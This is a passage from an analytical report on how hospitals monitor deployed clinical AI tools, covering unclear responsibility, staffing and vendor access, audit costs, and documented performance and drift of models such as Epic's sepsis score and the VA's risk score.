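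A department could correct for this if it knew how often people click on each kind of result, but finding that out requires the manual review that the button was meant to replace. The button also cannot reveal errors that the radiologist shares with the AI, such as a small bleed that both missed. It is still useful for collecting odd cases to discuss. One radiologist said that colleagues keep reporting errors if they regularly hear what came of their reports, and otherwise gradually return to their routine.

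### How each group leaves the job to another

The interviews are most useful for understanding how conscientious hospital staff can end up with an unmonitored tool, such as a risk score that passes from its developers to the ward.

The developers test the model and hand it over. A computer scientist told Owens and colleagues that making sure a deployment goes well was probably not the machine-learning researcher's job, because researchers already have to understand too many things outside their field. This person said the hospital's IT team might be a more obvious candidate.

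The same computer scientist then ruled out the IT team, as too weighed down by old software. Another said that IT departments don't recalibrate models because they are "too busy keeping the lights on". An IT department will notice when a score stops appearing. It is much less likely to notice that the scores still appear on time but have become less accurate. (The study has no separate category for hospital IT staff, so this may be largely a view of them from outside.)

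Hospitals often count on the clinicians who use the score to catch its mistakes. A legal expert in the study compared this to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer field. Even attentive clinicians can miss a pattern of failures because they see one patient at a time. An informaticist gave the hypothetical example of a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might notice a failure, another might notice one a few months later, and a third might have seen something similar the year before, but each would take it for a one-off. To find the pattern, someone has to collect the cases and know how many such patients the tool got right.

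A governance committee could monitor AI tools after deployment, but it focuses mainly on approvals. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed 22 people with experience of AI in radiology for *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (2025), half of them in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. A British radiation oncologist told them that getting a tool through initial governance takes so much work that monitoring it afterwards becomes "an afterthought", and that departments are surprised when asked for monthly reports. Some committees left monitoring to a clinical champion or to the people who had wanted to buy the tool, all of whom know it well but also have a reason to hope it works.

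Some hospitals rely on vendors for monitoring. An American radiologist at a non-academic hospital told Ganesh and colleagues that the hospital trusted vendors to report how their tools performed because it lacked resources. But a radiologist in the study by Chow and colleagues had received no monitoring suggestions from the vendor and had no way to send it feedback. Vendors may also be unable to check how a tool performs at a particular hospital, because privacy rules can keep them from the patient data. Contracts can settle some of this in advance, but without such terms the hospital may be waiting for figures that the vendor cannot produce.

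Each of these judgements is fairly sensible on its own, but each depends on a guess about what somebody else is doing, and no one is assigned to check the guesses. A British clinical scientist told Ganesh and colleagues that there was little point in working out how to monitor until someone agreed who was responsible. The scientist did not know whether that should be a central group or each department.

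Interviewees were much surer about who is responsible for what happens to the patient. Almost all of Ganesh and colleagues' participants said it was the clinician who uses the AI tool. This may help to hide the gap in monitoring, because a hospital can confidently name the doctor as responsible for a sepsis alert even though the doctor has no duty to recalculate the alert's sensitivity. Something similar could explain why respondents to the 2024 survey found it easier to name someone accountable than to say whether monitoring took place.

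Several participants in the responsibility vacuum study suggested remedies. One pointed to hospital laboratories, which must check approved tests locally and appoint a director who answers for them. The director can delegate the work, but inspectors still know who is responsible. Another participant wanted fixed intervals for each check, as in a car's service manual. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, similarly concludes that monitoring is more likely to lead to action when it has an owner, an escalation route and a committee structure.

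### Why maintenance earns less recognition than a launch

In many departments, someone volunteers to monitor AI. A European radiologist told Chow and colleagues of having to do AI work voluntarily, without pay or recognition of the time, though other interviewees had hours for it in their job plans. In the interviews by Ganesh and colleagues, much of the governance work was also voluntary, and some of it fell to medical students and residents, who are in the department only temporarily. A British clinical scientist said colleagues did the work because they thought it was right, not for money.

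Paid staff are hard to keep as well. An informaticist in the responsibility vacuum study described hiring junior engineers because academic centres can't afford senior ones, then training them until they were good enough to get better jobs elsewhere. When they leave, they take knowledge that is mostly unwritten, such as why a threshold was set where it is or which data feed fails after a software update. One of the computer scientists thought hospitals would have to create a new, well-paid role for maintaining models, since nobody currently in the process was a natural fit.

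Owens and colleagues, citing earlier research on technology, trace the low standing of this work to a wider American habit of rewarding inventors and "disrupters" over the people who keep things running. The interviewees themselves pointed to the fear of being left behind. One informaticist said that colleagues know about the biases in their models and data, and will admit it if pressed, but carry on because they do not want to miss out.

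Monitoring probably also gets less attention than launches because it is harder to build a career on. A launch has a date, a project team and something to show the board, while a year of successful monitoring may produce only reports showing that nothing went wrong.

Low recognition also helps to explain why oversight is so fragmented within hospitals. When monitoring is nobody's job, it depends on who happens to be interested. A medical physicist told Ganesh and colleagues that radiologists concentrate on the AI that detects abnormalities, while physicists care more about how machines acquire the images. Each group may monitor its own tools quite well, but a tool that interests nobody goes unchecked, and the hospital has no common method or record that would reveal the gap. Ganesh and colleagues call the staff who volunteer for this work "governance entrepreneurs", and they work inside strict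 hierarchies where they often have to justify their role to the people above them.

### Do hospitals prefer not to know?

Owens and colleagues go further than their interviewees, drawing on the sociologist Linsey McGoey's idea of "strategic ignorance". McGoey argues that organisations can cultivate ignorance when it protects their power or helps them avoid blame. A hospital that never checks a tool won't find out if it is failing, and the law does not always hold institutions liable for harm they say they didn't know about. On this account, hospitals benefit from the lack of monitoring, so it is more than an oversight.

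The interviews support the first half of the argument. Nearly all the participants talked about drift or about problems with data and models, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be why hospitals don't monitor. But no one quoted in the paper describes a hospital that decided against monitoring to protect itself from lawsuits, and the researchers take that motive from the literature.

A lack of staff, which participants discussed at length, would also explain the absence of monitoring data. To distinguish it from deliberate avoidance, a researcher would need cases in which monitoring required few resources and a hospital still declined it, or in which its lawyers advised against keeping a record. The nearest evidence comes from Ganesh and colleagues, whose participants in both countries named liability and reputation as possible barriers to sharing performance data with other hospitals.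 This does not show that the same concerns stop hospitals from collecting the data.

The evidence so far suggests that overload and unclear duties explain most of what the interviewees describe, and both are easier to fix than strategic ignorance. Strategic ignorance may still play a part, since an incentive to stay uninformed can influence people without their admitting it.

### Prediction tools at academic medical centres

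AI governance varies even among academic medical centres, which combine a hospital with teaching and research. For *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools*, Nong, Hamasha and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people at 13 American centres between October 2022 and January 2023. They found three styles of governance, which Becker's Hospital Review summarises in *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*. Some centres had explicit, thorough procedures for reviewing models. Others were adapting the procedures they already used for the EHR or for older decision-support software. At the rest, one person decided whether to put a model into use, with no consistent requirement to evaluate it.

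In that last arrangement, everyone knows who decides on approval, so there is no responsibility vacuum on that point. But the quality of oversight depends on one person's habits and free time. A hospital can therefore establish who is in charge and still have no routine monitoring.

In a companion paper, *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), one interviewee said their centre had perhaps half of a statistician's time for this work, plus some of the interviewee's own time and a faculty member's. The same person found it a little scary to hear a community hospital describe using its vendor's analytical tools "straight out of the box", with no local evaluation or adjustment. Another interviewee said that smaller hospitals typically just take the vendor's package. Only four of the 13 centres made bias or equity a priority in governing their models, and the researchers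 thought those four did so mostly because particular staff took a personal interest.

A few years earlier, Watson, Hutyra and colleagues (2020) interviewed 33 people at 19 academic centres for *Overcoming barriers to the adoption and implementation of predictive modeling*. Some of the centres were only beginning to explore whether predictive models were useful. By the time Nong and colleagues did their interviews, the question had become who should govern the models.

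DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) covers a July meeting in Los Angeles of about 50 health system executives, academics and sponsors. It reports that procedures for approving AI now exist almost everywhere, but that people have much less to say about who checks a tool eighteen months later. The executives also worried about AI features that vendors switch on in products already under contract, such as personnel software, without review by an approval committee. The article is a trade report of a discussion, not research, but it agrees closely with the interview studies.

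In September 2025 Paige Nong and colleagues held a workshop with ten leaders in health IT, AI and data analytics from six Minnesota health systems. Their summary appears in the abstracts of the *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* (2026). The leaders were all concerned about how to monitor whether tools work and how to standardise evaluation. They found that vendors often supplied too little information to judge a particular tool, and they wanted dashboards showing how models perform and whether they repay their cost.

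They also said they used AI mainly for documentation and operations and rarely for clinical purposes. This is odd, because many American hospitals reported predicting inpatient risks with AI that same year. These six systems may be unusual, or the leaders may have been thinking of the new generative tools and no longer considered a sepsis score that had been running for years to be AI. If they no longer did, the older scores could easily be missing from their inventories too.

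### How the interviews fit with the surveys

The interviews suggest much weaker monitoring than the national survey, in which 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported monitoring at least one model and 58% reported monitoring all or most. Both can be accurate, mainly because the survey counted a single check after launch as monitoring. The physician-scientist whose hospital compares each tool once with its published performance called this "pretty elementary". If the hospital did this for most of its models, it would be among the 58%, and the interviewers would still be right to call its monitoring ad hoc.

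This Week Health describes how Jefferson, a health system, expanded two AI committees into ten subcommittees, for subjects including imaging, bias and performance tracking. A chief information officer who sits on such committees would also have good grounds for a favourable answer. In the same article, however, Benjamin Hohmuth, a physician, says that the tools for governing and monitoring AI lag behind the AI in use.

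The choice of participants could bias the interview evidence in either direction. Academic centres have more data scientists than most hospitals, so a sample drawn from them should make American monitoring look better than it is. But people who agree to an hour-long interview about AI governance are often those most bothered by its absence, and they may dwell on failures. Of the 36 radiologists Chow and colleagues approached, 20 declined or did not reply. Chow conducted all the interviews, knew nine of the 16 participants professionally, and worked for a radiology AI company at the time. This could have made participants politer about vendors, although several criticised them.

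None of these studies can show how common good monitoring is. Owens and colleagues infer a vacuum across the whole health care sector from the absence of structured plans in their interviews, which is more than 21 interviews can support. Even if they had picked 21 hospitals at random and found no structured programme in any of them, up to about 13% of all hospitals could still have had one (at 13%, the chance of missing them all would be 0.87²¹, or roughly 5%). Their sample was not random, and it consisted of individual people rather than hospitals. More interviews would not solve this problem. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) interviewed 89 professionals and identified eight decision points in how American health systems adopt AI. Their study describes the process more fully but does not estimate how many hospitals follow it.

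Small samples are much less of a problem for identifying the mechanism. Three separate teams heard people say that monitoring was not their job or disagree about whose job it was, and two of the teams heard this in Europe as well as in the United States. In Britain, the National Health Service has paid for AI tools centrally, yet hospitals there still varied widely in how they governed them. Finding the same confusion under such different funding systems suggests that American hospital finance is not its main cause. However, the teams recruited similar people, and Ganesh and colleagues cite the radiologist study, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

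The largest gap in the interviews is small independent hospitals. Independent hospitals reported the least monitoring of any group in the survey, but the interviews contain almost nothing from their staff. Most of what interviewees said about these hospitals is hearsay from academic centres. Duties may be clearer where one person runs the whole IT department, but that person may never have had time to ask whether the vendor's sepsis score works.

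## The money, staff and vendor access that monitoring needs

Monitoring a single AI tool takes work from analysts, clinicians, IT staff and managers, who usually have separate budgets and other jobs. It also needs data that the vendor may control. When time or access runs short, each department tends to check only the part of the tool it can see, which is one reason oversight inside hospitals is fragmented.

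### The recurring work for one tool

To recalculate the sensitivity of a deterioration alert, an analyst has to extract its scores and match them to the patients' later records. Someone then has to decide which patients deteriorated. In acute care this is often clear from the record within hours or days, but Kopanitsa found that outcomes for imaging and diagnostic tools took weeks to arrive. If the record is ambiguous, a nurse or doctor has to read the chart.

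The results often feed a dashboard, which needs upkeep because a renamed laboratory field can break it without anyone noticing. The tool's owner and the governance committee have to meet to discuss the results. Somebody should repeat the checks each time the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes a record template.

Retiring a tool also takes work, because staff have to disconnect it, preserve its records and move its users to something else. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, examined 12 deployments of AI for tasks such as documentation and scheduling, and found direct evidence of a permanent withdrawal in only one. In that case, a government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025 because few people used it and it overlapped with other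 systems. Until then, departments had been updating its content on top of their normal work. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that some American hospitals have also dropped AI products that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant.

### Published hours and costs

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of the staff hours an audit takes. The Stanford team audited two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year. Clinicians use the scores to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. Waiting a year for the true outcomes would have taken too long, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years, and compared the answers with the scores.

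The audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of three settings, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours. In the two settings where the team needed colleagues' judgements, it spent about 24 hours requesting them and another 24 organising chocolates to reward replies. The replies themselves took only six or seven hours. With the code already written, the team thought it could repeat the audit in 75 hours.

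Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* and the abstract of the Stanford paper both give 115 hours as the time spent auditing both models. The paper's breakdown shows that 115 hours was the average per setting, and that the three settings together took 344 hours.

This was a single audit, but it gives a rough idea of how much time regular audits would take. American hospitals that use AI report more than nine uses on average. Auditing nine tools once a year, at 75 hours each, would take 675 hours, or about a third of a full-time post. Auditing them every quarter would take 2,700 hours, or about 1.3 posts. Automation would lower these figures, and a scheduling tool would not need such a thorough audit, but the figures don't include time to fix the problems that audits find.

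Reviewing text by hand can take even longer. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at UW Health in Wisconsin with only 20 clinicians, in which professional coders spent 598 hours checking whether an ambient scribe's notes supported the recorded diagnoses. The team decided it could not sustain this for a larger group and built a language model to do the checking. The model's overall compliance scores tracked the coders' closely (a correlation of 0.97), but on average it found only about two-thirds of the diagnosis codes it should have.

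*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports the costs of testing seven versions of Hyperscribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, on criteria for judging notes from 823 cases. Generating and scoring about 57,000 notes cost roughly $25,000 in computing, or about $3,600 per version. Checking an update can therefore be fairly cheap once a test set exists.

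| Recurring task | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 1 hour per setting | Pulling Epic's scores once at Stanford |
| Outcome labelling | 10 to 60 hours per setting | Clinicians' judgements at Stanford, including requests and rewards |
| Chart or note review | 598 hours | Diagnosis coding in UW Health's scribe pilot |
| Dashboard upkeep | None | |
| Meetings | 1 to 2 hours per setting | Presenting the Stanford results once |
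| Version checks | About $3,600 per version | Computing for Hyperscribe, after 919 clinician hours of preparation |
| Retirement | None | |

The low end of the labelling range comes from oncology, where two doctors on the audit team assessed their own patients, so nobody had to chase colleagues for labels.

These figures come from different tools, so their sum isn't the cost of monitoring any one tool. Wang and Wang found no cost estimate that another hospital could use, and nobody appears to have published the full yearly cost of monitoring a clinical AI tool. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* budgets for annual audits, software updates and training for a cancer alert, but no hospital had deployed the alert, so the amounts are assumptions.

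### What executives say they lack

In 2026 the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS published a survey of 25 health system executives. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% said their organisations evaluated third-party AI tools before deployment, but only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing them. Such an environment might be a copy of the EHR where a hospital can experiment without affecting patients. It would be just as useful after deployment, for testing a vendor's update.

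The survey also found that 63% called their approach to AI developing or ad hoc. One executive probably skipped the question, since 15 out of 24 gives 63% and no whole number out of 25 does. Each person moves the result by about four percentage points. Even if the researchers had picked the executives at random, 11 out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to two-thirds of health systems having a test environment. UPMC also has some interest in the subject because it has built its own testing platform, Ahavi.

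The executives named limited resources, too little time and a shortage of specialists as the leading barriers to adopting AI. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports different results from a slightly larger survey. In autumn 2024, 43 of the 67 non-profit health systems in the Scottsdale Institute, a collaborative network, gave complete answers, and each ranked six barriers to developing or deploying AI.

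| Barrier | Systems ranking it first or second |
|---|---|
| Immature AI tools | 33 of 43 (77%) |
| Financial concerns | 20 (47%) |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 17 (40%) |
| Low use by clinicians | 7 (17%) |
| Insufficient in-house expertise or technology | 6 (14%) |
| Lack of leadership support | 3 (7%) |

Neither survey asked about barriers to monitoring, and a health system may well have enough experts to launch its tools but too few to monitor them. The ranking was similar for systems above and below $5 billion in yearly revenue, but only one of the 43 systems had revenue below $1 billion, so this provides little evidence about small hospitals.

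### What a hospital needs from its vendor

To monitor a tool it has bought, a hospital needs a log of every output, with the time and the model version. It also needs to know which inputs the model received, what the vendor designed it to do, and when the vendor plans to change it.

Vendors may supply only some of what monitoring needs. For one of the two Stanford models, Epic's documentation gave the type of model, its 46 inputs and two suggested alert thresholds. The software calculated new scores every day, but the auditors could not retrieve past ones. They had to use scores from a single day in each setting, so they could not have seen whether the model's performance was changing. The obstacle was access rather than labour, since extracting the available scores took an hour.

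A hospital in this position can start saving the scores itself and compare them with its own patients' outcomes. It can also count missing inputs and rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update to see whether the answers change. These checks do not require knowing how the model works, though without that knowledge the hospital may struggle to explain a change it finds. Executives in the UPMC and KLAS survey said testing was difficult when AI was embedded in a vendor's platform or when they could not run it on their own data.

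Vendors have some fair reasons for limiting access. A competitor could copy a model from its full code and training data, and each export of patient data creates another copy to protect. Storing years of scores for every customer also costs money. But vendors have less reason to withhold a dated notice that the model has changed, because the notice reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

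A hospital can settle much of this in the contract before it buys a tool. In *Paying for clinical AI*, Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) want vendors to disclose changes in their prices or billing units, and hospitals to design workflows that let them replace one tool with another. Wang and Wang recommend agreeing in advance on export formats, termination rights, how long to keep records, and the vendor's help with shutting a tool down. To monitor a tool, a hospital would also want notice of updates and access to logs.

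Logs have to be kept until the outcomes are known. In a British trial of a monitoring service, the software kept raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that, so they could report two of their three kinds of monitoring only for the other site.

The strength of a hospital's contract depends on its bargaining position. A hospital can refuse to renew a stand-alone scribe, but it can hardly threaten to replace its whole record system over one sepsis score. A vendor may also charge less in exchange for commercial rights to clinical data, as Natarajan and colleagues point out.

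### Monitoring products

Hospitals can get some monitoring software ready-made. Epic has published a free package called seismometer for comparing a model's scores with outcomes in local records, but a hospital still needs analysts to use it.

The British trial, reported in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), tested a commercial service from the company Newton's Tree. The service, FAMOS, monitored two vendors' chest X-ray tools at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts. It looks for unusual images, for changes in how often the AI reports each abnormality after allowing for patients' age and sex, and for changes in how often radiology staff accept the AI's results. These checks save a great deal of labour because nobody has to establish the correct diagnosis, but for the same reason they can warn of a change but cannot show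 whether the AI is right.

At one trust, staff agreed with the AI more often as the sessions went on. The researchers suggest that staff were coming to rely on it too much, though they could also have been learning when to trust it. The trial simulated live use with old X-rays, and several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, so the trial shows that the service can run inside a hospital but not that it prevents harm.

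IHI says that no off-the-shelf product can yet continuously track performance, compare groups of patients and detect drift as it happens. It reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

### Who pays and who gains

Hospitals can easily leave monitoring out of a purchase budget because the vendor's invoice doesn't include it. Natarajan and colleagues describe an academic health system that offered an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a ten-person team for installation, training, support and troubleshooting.

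Staff can cost more than software. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, put vendors' prices at $10,000 to $100,000 a year per product, and note that one specialist for in-house AI development can cost over $100,000. A department that paid for a cheap tool and its own analyst would have to justify more than double the price of the tool alone. Economic evaluations of medical AI often leave out such costs. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 evaluations, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% operating costs.

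The savings from a tool may not produce money for monitoring either. Three Taiwanese hospitals used a language model to help write nursing handovers, at a running cost of $1,871 to $2,464 a month. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* estimates that it saved nurses 474 to 981 hours a month, worth $4,740 to $9,810. But the study acknowledges that this sum isn't available to spend unless the hospitals cut overtime or staffing. The saved time goes to the nurses, who still have to check and correct each draft, so the salary of an analyst to monitor the tool would have to come from somewhere else.

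Patients gain most from monitoring when it prevents an error, but the hospital may never see a financial return. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong and colleagues' possible reasons for skipping local evaluation include a lack of financial incentives, cost, and a belief that nobody requires it.

Hospitals seem to measure what helps them justify a purchase. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, 74% of health systems always measured how much staff used their AI tools, while 17% always measured effects on health equity. The 598 hours of review at UW Health fit this pattern, because an insurer can refuse a claim when the diagnosis lacks supporting documentation.

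### Whether a lack of money explains irregular monitoring

Even a wealthy health system can be slow to monitor its AI tools, so a lack of resources doesn't fully explain why monitoring isn't routine. Mayo Clinic's radiology AI team started deploying its own algorithms in 2019 and has since released 17, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Yet Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that monitoring began "in earnest" only in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

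The Mayo department had the engineers and computing power to build 17 algorithms, so it could probably have paid for a weekly count of how often each one ran. The team now makes that count and has found two algorithms that had stopped receiving scans. Mayo already had some protection, because a person reviews the output of every algorithm. In 2024, each algorithm got a written monitoring plan. A steering committee also requires a yearly review of each one.

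Other large hospitals are in a similar position to Mayo. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, the interviewees who described yearly or one-off checks worked at large academic centres. In the 2024 national survey, about a third of the largest hospitals with predictive AI did not report monitoring most of it.

Money still matters, partly because hospitals underestimate how much they will need. Diaz (2026), in *Mayo AI chief*, reports Mayo's chief AI officer saying that maintenance costs are far higher than expected. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how upkeep competes with a constant stream of new projects for the same team's time. A larger budget may not help such a team, because it could bring more projects. Someone has to reserve time to maintain the old tools, and a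 compulsory review gives managers a reason to do so.

### Small and independent hospitals

Much of the cost of monitoring is fixed. An audit like Stanford's would take nearly as many hours at a 25-bed hospital as at a large one, because the code, the analysis and the number of patients to label hardly depend on the number of beds. The small hospital would spread those hours over far fewer patients, and it probably has no analyst to do the work. It also has fewer cases from which to judge a tool.

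Small hospitals are also less able to hold vendors to account, even though they rely most on vendors' own descriptions of their products. In *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a position paper on children's imaging worldwide, Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe that smaller centres often lack the people to assess vendors' claims or negotiate for suitable tools.

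Hospitals could ease these shortages by sharing the work. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which tracks how algorithms perform in real use, and a quality programme called ARCH-AI. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends building on both. Chow and colleagues suggest that regional imaging networks support small hospitals. Nong has pointed to the regional extension centres that the federal government set up to help medical facilities adopt EHRs, which could be a model for technical help with AI.

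A shared team could write the extraction code once, run the statistics for twenty hospitals, and test each vendor update for all of them. FAMOS suggests that this is technically feasible, since it processes images inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a central dashboard, but both of its trial sites were large. Wang and Wang warn that a regional platform needs clear funding and accountability, and may just move the work to another organisation whose capacity nobody has measured. A small hospital would still need someone to read the occasional chart and respond to alarms, with the authority to turn the tool off.

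Hospitals can reduce the load further by matching monitoring to each tool's risk. IHI reports that many organisations have begun sorting their tools into risk tiers, with more frequent reviews for those that affect treatment. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI scribes, advises community hospitals to choose a few feasible measures, such as the quality of communication with patients, which they can assess through surveys they already run.

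This helps most with the least important tools, because a small hospital's sepsis alert belongs in the top tier just as it would at a university hospital. At a minimum, staff could count missing scores every week and review a sample of alerts and missed cases each quarter. If the hospital cannot do that, and no shared service can do it instead, it has good reason to leave the alert switched off.

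## How deployed tools have performed over time

Researchers have followed only a few clinical AI tools through months or years of use. Some performed poorly from the start, some got worse, and some kept working despite large changes in the patients and the hospital. Problems were usually discovered because nurses complained or researchers reviewed stored data, often years later.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

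Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

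Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts were followed by sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

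Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, since a warning is of little use by then. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

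All the data came from before the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot explain the low score. Routine monitoring for drift might not have revealed the problem. If the model performed this poorly from the start, a monthly chart of its AUROC would have shown a steady line near 0.63, which would look reassuring to anyone who didn't know what the vendor had promised.

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The share of inpatients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

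That rise could have happened without the model becoming less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the number of inpatients had fallen by 35%, which left a sicker group. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have covered 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts, which brought the daily total to 1,363. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

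Either way, the nurses had more alerts to answer. A weekly count of alerts would have shown the increase without anyone having to determine which patients had sepsis. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had already reached 15% a week before it reached 21%, so a count at Michigan might have given some warning.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems immediately after each introduced it. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

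| Health system | Period | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Aug 2023 to Feb 2025 | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | Aug to Sept 2024 | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | Oct 2023 to Oct 2024 | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

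The old version of Epic's sepsis model ran silently on the same patients, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and its AUROCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. Even so, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Thresholds varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

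The 60% figure also excludes 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet. If the model gives no usable warning for those patients, it caught about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases before onset (0.6 × 0.7).

These results show only how the new version performed at first. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tracked it week by week at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts. It ran silently on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024, and they detected no drift. That is reassuring, but the test lasted less than six months, and nobody changed the model during that time.

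AUROC also depends heavily on which patients a hospital includes. In their figures, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and such patients are fairly easy to rank below someone with sepsis. If a hospital stopped counting them, its AUROC would drop sharply even though the model hadn't changed.

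Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version for live predictions.

### Vanderbilt's readmission and suicide-risk models

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee examined two models in its live record system, using scores stored at the time of each prediction. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) reports the results month by month.

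LACE+, a model from Ontario, predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Vanderbilt calibrated it to its own patients, then tracked the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio varied without a significant trend for the first two and a half years. In the last year it may have begun to fall, which could mean the model was overestimating risk or the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

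The other model, VSAIL, estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. Vanderbilt measured how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case (1 divided by the positive predictive value). The monthly median was 19 in the first year after December 2019. The number jumped in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136.

The cause was the hospital's decision to apply VSAIL to a much broader group of patients. The number was 22 among the original group, so the model's performance had barely changed for them. An analyst who saw only the total might have retrained a model that was working. Breaking the figure down by clinic or patient group would have revealed the cause, and a silent trial in the new clinics would have shown the extra screening work before staff had to do it.

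### The Veterans Affairs risk score

The best-documented decline comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs federal hospitals and clinics for veterans. Its Care Assessment Needs score estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The VA treats patients with scores in the top tenth as high-risk, and several of its offices track how many of them receive palliative care.

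Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the risk scores of 7.2 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020. The share of the high-risk group who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020. They estimate that this drift added 18,288 false positives.

Most of the fall probably reflects a change in how often veterans went into hospital or died, more than a loss of the model's ability to find the right people. The model caught about 48% of these outcomes in both years, but their frequency fell from 3.76% to 2.97% of veterans. Since the VA always flags a tenth of its patients, fewer outcomes mean more false alarms. Keeping the model's 2016 sensitivity (48.4%) and false positive rate (8.5%) but using the 2020 frequency gives a positive predictive value of

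(0.484 × 2.97) ÷ (0.484 × 2.97 + 0.085 × 97.03) ≈ 15%.

The lower frequency therefore accounts for more than three of the four percentage points. Retraining would not have recovered many of those points, though the VA could have flagged fewer patients.

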